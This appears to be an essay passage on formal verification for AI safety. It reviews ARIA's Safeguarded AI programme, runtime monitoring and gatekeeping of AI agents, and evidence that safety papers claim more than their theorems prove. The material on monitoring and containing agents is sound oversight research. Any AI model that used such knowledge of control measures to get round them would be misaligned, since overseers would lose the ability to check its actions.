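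*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents. When AI translates ordinary-language instructions into formal specifications, the syntax is usually correct but the meaning is often wrong, so a proof may verify something other than what the instructions meant. This fits Dickson's prediction that specification would be harder to automate than proof, although some of the studies used models from as early as 2022.

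According to the survey, only monitoring of agents as they run has reached commercial use, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps at a time. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agents completing their tasks safely. No method was simultaneously sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work.

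*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says verification can secure large parts of the vulnerable components but cannot remove all risks. It also overstates what verification does by describing it as guaranteeing that AI systems "behave exactly as intended", since a proof covers what people specified, not what they intended.

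The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann, its present director, writes in the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally had a political aim as well as a technical one. It was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, AI specially trained to use them, and applications such as controlling physical systems.

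ARIA cancelled the second part in November 2025 and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this was partly because developers had released dangerous capabilities more openly than the programme had assumed. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

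In August 2026, ARIA moved the programme from the research area described in Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) to a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The move was mostly administrative and didn't change any active funding.

The programme is due to end in late 2027, and much of its work is still in progress. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory projects, some of them finished, meant to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains. Eight newer projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

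This is a much narrower goal than proving a whole AI system safe, but there is better evidence that it can be achieved. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a helicopter that carried people. ARIA plans a similar test. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) advertised between £2 million and £3 million for a team to look for ways to break in using AI tools.

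## How often papers claim more than they prove

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI safety papers overstate their theorems, including papers on certified robustness, barrier functions, conformal prediction and safe reinforcement learning. Critics have argued from individual cases, as Cullen and colleagues did about robustness certificates and Kobeissi did about verified cryptography. A handful of cases can't show how common the problem is.

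An audit of about 100 randomly chosen papers would be enough to estimate how often papers overclaim, to within 10 percentage points 95% of the time. Two people would read each paper, compare the boldest sentence of its abstract with the theorem, and decide whether the sentence claims more. That decision is the hard part, because people disagree about what a sentence claims.

Until somebody does this, the nearest evidence comes from studies that counted related things, such as missing arguments, undiscussed limitations and mistakes in proofs.

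### What researchers have counted

In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) checked whether papers from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave complete arguments that their methods work. They screened all 679 papers and analysed 121 that proposed a new method of supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. They argued that to conclude such a method works, researchers must test it, compare it with guessing and with the best existing method, and show that the difference is unlikely to be chance. All but one of the papers included tests on real data, but only 9% included a comparison with guessing, 55% a comparison with an established best method, and 3% a formal statistical comparison. At best two of the 121 contained the whole argument.

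Those criteria are strict, since a method that beats a strong rival by a wide margin probably beats guessing too. The three reviewers also often disagreed about whether a paper had used the best existing method. More importantly, Király and colleagues deliberately ignored whether the mathematics was correct, and they excluded papers with only theoretical results. They found gaps between experiments and conclusions, and gaps between theorems and conclusions may be more or less common.

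In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed work much closer to AI safety. They selected 46 studies from 916 search results, all published between 2020 and mid-2025, that applied methods such as neural network verification and control barrier functions. They scored each study on nine questions about quality, including whether it discussed limitations, challenges or threats to validity. Seven studies did so explicitly, six did so partly, and the other 33 (72%) did not. Many of the studies also used small benchmarks from a single field and included no test under real conditions.

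A paper can omit a discussion of limitations without overstating its result, if the theorem states every assumption and the abstract summarises the theorem accurately. But readers then have to work out which assumptions might fail in a real car or aircraft, and the authors are usually much better placed to do that.

Mistakes in proofs are easier to count than overstatements because there is a right answer. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to search for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, and GPT-5 found 60% of those. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the average paper contains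 about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes.

Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a typing error in an equation. However, GPT-5 reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. One paper on optimal control had a proof that divided a policy's probability density by another density, but the policy always picks a single action and therefore has no density. The mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues warn that the exact counts are uncertain, because people disagreed with GPT-5 and with each other about which mistakes were substantive.

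A paper overstates its result when its title or abstract claims more than its theorem states. This can happen even when the proof is correct, and a paper with a wrong proof may still summarise its theorem accurately.

Even the best journals of pure mathematics publish theorems with missing assumptions. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers into the formal language Lean, then had AI models audit the results. In seven of the 50 papers, a theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing. One theorem, for example, gives an upper bound proportional to the logarithm of a number ℓ. The theorem fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, but the paper omits the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

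Nearly all of these omissions were trivial, and a specialist would fill in the missing assumption without noticing. The assumptions that safety papers leave out of their abstracts usually matter more. For example, readers can't assume that an attacker will respect a size limit or that a toxicity classifier is accurate.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Eight language models scored each claim from 0 (well supported by the rest of the paper) to 1 (clearly overstated). The aim was to train a model to detect overstatement. The sample is poorly suited to estimating how common overstatement is, because it includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score.

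In a demonstration, James and colleagues reworded a finding from a paper whose evidence was experimental. The version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and the version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. This was an easy case because the paper contained no such proof. Overstatements in safety papers are harder to detect because there is usually a proof of something narrower than the claim.

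*ScientistCrew* (2026) suggests that AI checkers struggle to catch overclaiming. People audited five finished papers written by AI systems and found that the numbers were almost always right. The usual fault was one or two sentences per paper that read like fair summaries but claimed more than the experiments had tested. The system's own AI auditor had approved such sentences. For instance, it accepted a claim about linear classifiers in general because the results supported it for logistic regression, which is one kind of linear classifier.

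### Theorems added for show

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) is the best-known criticism of theorems in machine learning. It objects to "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they are connected. A common form is the spurious theorem, which authors add to make their experiments look more authoritative, although it doesn't support the paper's main claims. Lipton and Steinhardt don't give a rate either.

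One example came from Steinhardt's own work, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little bearing on the paper's algorithm. Another was the convergence theorem in the Adam paper, which was false and didn't address the non-convex problems in the rest of the paper. Lipton recalled that, early in his PhD, an experienced colleague advised him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing what persuades reviewers, not recommending it as good practice.

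Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that fairness researchers have used legal terms such as "disparate impact" as names for simple equations, which has misinformed policymakers about how easy fairness is to achieve. The word "safe" causes similar confusion in reinforcement learning, where it can mean that a system's average cost is below 25.

Lipton and Steinhardt took their examples from their own papers and those of established researchers, to avoid singling out students who would find it hard to reply. Examples chosen this way can't show how common spurious theorems are. They also say that they don't offer a balanced picture and that they are only speculating when they suggest the problem is growing.

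Unlike an inflated abstract, a spurious theorem can mislead readers even when every sentence about it is accurate. Readers tend to assume that a theorem in a safety paper is the main reason to believe the system is safe, when often the main reason is that somebody tested it.

### An irrelevant equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether irrelevant mathematics impresses readers. The participants were 200 American adults, recruited online, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of the research in two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records.

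For each participant, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence. It described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. It made no sense in either abstract. Half the participants saw it in one abstract and half in the other, so that differences in quality between the abstracts would cancel out. The table shows how many points higher, on average, people rated the abstract with the equation.

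| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The effect was statistically significant for the last two fields and for the whole group. Experience reading research did not protect people from it, since those who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

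Most reviewers of AI papers belong in the first row, which showed no sign of an effect. With 69 people, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 3, so a large effect in this group is unlikely. The experiment gives little support to the idea that equations impress technical reviewers. But it doesn't refute Lipton's colleague, because Eriksson tested only nonsense mathematics, on people who were paid 50 cents and had no responsibility for the outcome. A spurious theorem is usually correct mathematics with a weak connection to the paper's claim, and a reviewer who can follow the proof may still not ask whether it supports that claim.

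The result is more worrying for other readers of safety papers. Many journalists, officials and managers have degrees in the fields where the equation impressed readers, and they have to interpret phrases like "provably safe". Eriksson suspects that such readers are impressed because they lack the training to judge the mathematics, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

### Ten papers and their theorems

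The table compares a prominent phrase from each of ten papers with the paper's theorem. For each kind of guarantee, the first paper is well known and the second is from 2025 or 2026. Seven of the phrases come from titles. The phrases from Achiam and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues come from abstracts, and the one from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues comes from the text. The last column lists the main checks that the phrase leaves out. These papers are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often papers claim more than they prove.

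| Kind | Paper | Phrase | What the theorem assumes and concludes | Checks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | "Certified Adversarial Robustness" | If a change stays within a certain L2 distance, it can't alter an ideal vote over noisy copies | Does the model match reality? |
| Robustness | Lin and colleagues (2026) | "Fast Certified Robustness" | The same, if the formula that supplies the votes is close enough to the network | Is the proved object the one that runs? |
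| Stability | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) | No accidents "from a Planning perspective" | If other drivers brake within assumed limits, a car that follows the rules causes no crash | Does the model match reality? |
| Stability | *BarrierSteer* (2026) | "LLM Safety via Learning Barrier Steering" | A learned classifier's score stays within bounds | Does the property match the harm? |
| Conformal | Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) | "Conformal Factuality Guarantees" | If new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, a chosen share of answers contains no false claim | Every case or only on average? |
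| Conformal | Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026) | "Improving Factuality" | The same, with experiments that show more even results across topics | None |
| Expectation | Achiam and colleagues (2017) | "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" | If the program solves each update exactly, the average cost exceeds the budget by at most an error term | Is the proved object the one that runs? |
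| Expectation | Chittepu and colleagues (2025) | "High-Confidence Safety Constraints" | If test averages follow a bell curve, the program rarely releases a model whose average harm score is over the limit | Does the property match the harm? Every case or only on average? |
| Convergence | Rafailov and colleagues (2023) | Solves "the standard RLHF problem" | If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and the model is unrestricted, two training methods have the same optimum | Does the model match reality? Is the proved object the one that runs? |
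| Convergence | Plaut and colleagues (2025) | "via Asking for Help" | If lessons carry over to similar situations, average regret and the rate of questions approach zero | None |

The marks in the last column are debatable. A stricter reader would fail Plaut and colleagues' paper because "Safe" in its title describes something that is true only in the limit. A more lenient reader would pass Mohri and Hashimoto's because specialists can learn all they need to know from the word "conformal". An audit would need rules for such cases, including which readers a claim must be clear to.

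A few extra words would close several of the gaps. Cohen and colleagues, for example, name their measure of size in their abstract. *BarrierSteer* could claim safer scores instead of safety. The abstract on Direct Preference Optimization would need a whole clause about how it assumes people choose, but the clause is worth adding because people often violate that assumption.

Careful wording is easy to find in the body of recent papers. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents the standard guarantee and adds that it is marginal. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether that guarantee is clinically relevant, because a hospital that draws an unlucky calibration set may get poor coverage. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies simulated robots that learn to walk, warns that fewer falls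 in simulation are "not a real-world safety guarantee".

People who repeat a result tend to leave out its conditions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists formal guarantees as a main advantage of these methods, because they provide confidence that an agent "will not deviate into unsafe states during learning or deployment". The passage omits the condition that the agent's surroundings have to match the model. Someone who learns about the field from a survey may never see the original theorem.

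### Why authors choose strong wording

Papers with bolder abstracts tend to get more attention. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) studied 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles ranging from a sleep-deprived PhD student's to a famous researcher's. GPT-4o compared the real abstract with each imitation and judged which made stronger claims. All 31 abstracts describe the same work, so the resulting score reflects the wording and not the strength of the findings.

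Qiu and colleagues found that papers with more visionary wording received more citations and media coverage, even after controlling for the reviewers' assessments. Scores for such wording also rose sharply after 2023, which they attribute largely to AI writing tools. A strongly worded abstract can still be accurate, and the correlation doesn't prove that the wording caused the extra citations. But an author who believes that strong wording attracts citations has a reason to write "provably safe".

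Reviewers are not well placed to stop overclaiming. According to Bianchi and colleagues, submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. Reviewers who miss such errors will presumably also let through a title that slightly overstates a correct theorem.

Lipton and Steinhardt consider the objection that higher standards would slow research down, and that a fast, messy process might make more progress overall. They accept that the objection has some merit, especially where careful experiments would be expensive. It is much weaker for claims about guarantees. Researchers who have proved a theorem already know its assumptions, so they need only a few minutes to write an accurate abstract, though it may lose them some citations.

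### What NeurIPS asks of authors

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist, which they print with the paper. One question, reproduced in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The guidelines add that claims should match the theoretical and experimental results, and that the abstract or introduction should state important assumptions and limitations. Another question, reproduced in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), is whether the paper gives all assumptions and a complete and correct proof for each theoretical result. For the question on limitations, authors should discuss how their assumptions might fail in practice.

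An author who followed all this conscientiously would avoid most overstatements. But authors answer the questions about their own papers, and the guidelines warn that any answer except "yes" to the question about claims "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The questions about claims and proofs are also separate, and nobody makes authors check the abstract against the proof's assumptions. They can list every assumption in an appendix, truthfully answer "yes" about the proof, and then answer "yes" about an abstract that leaves the assumptions out.

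NeurIPS also tells reviewers of theory papers to put correctness first and to consider whether the assumptions are appropriate, though it doesn't expect them to verify every line. But an assumption can be appropriate for a theorem and still be false for a robot used in the paper's experiments.

One more question would be which theorem supports each safety claim in the title or abstract, what that theorem assumes, and which of those assumptions the tested system meets. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes experiments with humanoid and flying robots, already answers most of this question. It acknowledges in its discussion section that the experiments used fewer trial runs than the theorem requires and updates of the wrong size, that the standard training techniques introduce biases nobody has tightly bounded, and that the guarantees are loose compared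 with the safety the robots achieved. The robots' good record is therefore evidence from testing, and the theorem mainly explains why the method is sensible to try.

Proof assistants can help with the first half of the problem. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean checks of its two most important theorems and calls for this to become normal for suitable results in machine learning theory. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents an AI tool that finds gaps in a paper's proofs and produces a version checked in Lean, consulting the author if a repair would change a main result. Formal proofs are also becoming much easier to produce. Browning and colleagues report that AI systems had produced them for 40 of their 50 theorems by October 2026.

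A theorem stated in Lean must include every assumption its proof needs, which would prevent omissions like the seven in the *Annals*. But the abstract is still written in English, and *PaperFormalizer* leaves the author to make every decision about what the paper claims.

The remaining option is criticism after publication. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to publish more of it, and *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a permanent track for it. Such a track would probably work better for false theorems than for true ones with inflated titles, since a researcher can build a paper around a counterexample but would struggle to build one around a title that omits "on average".
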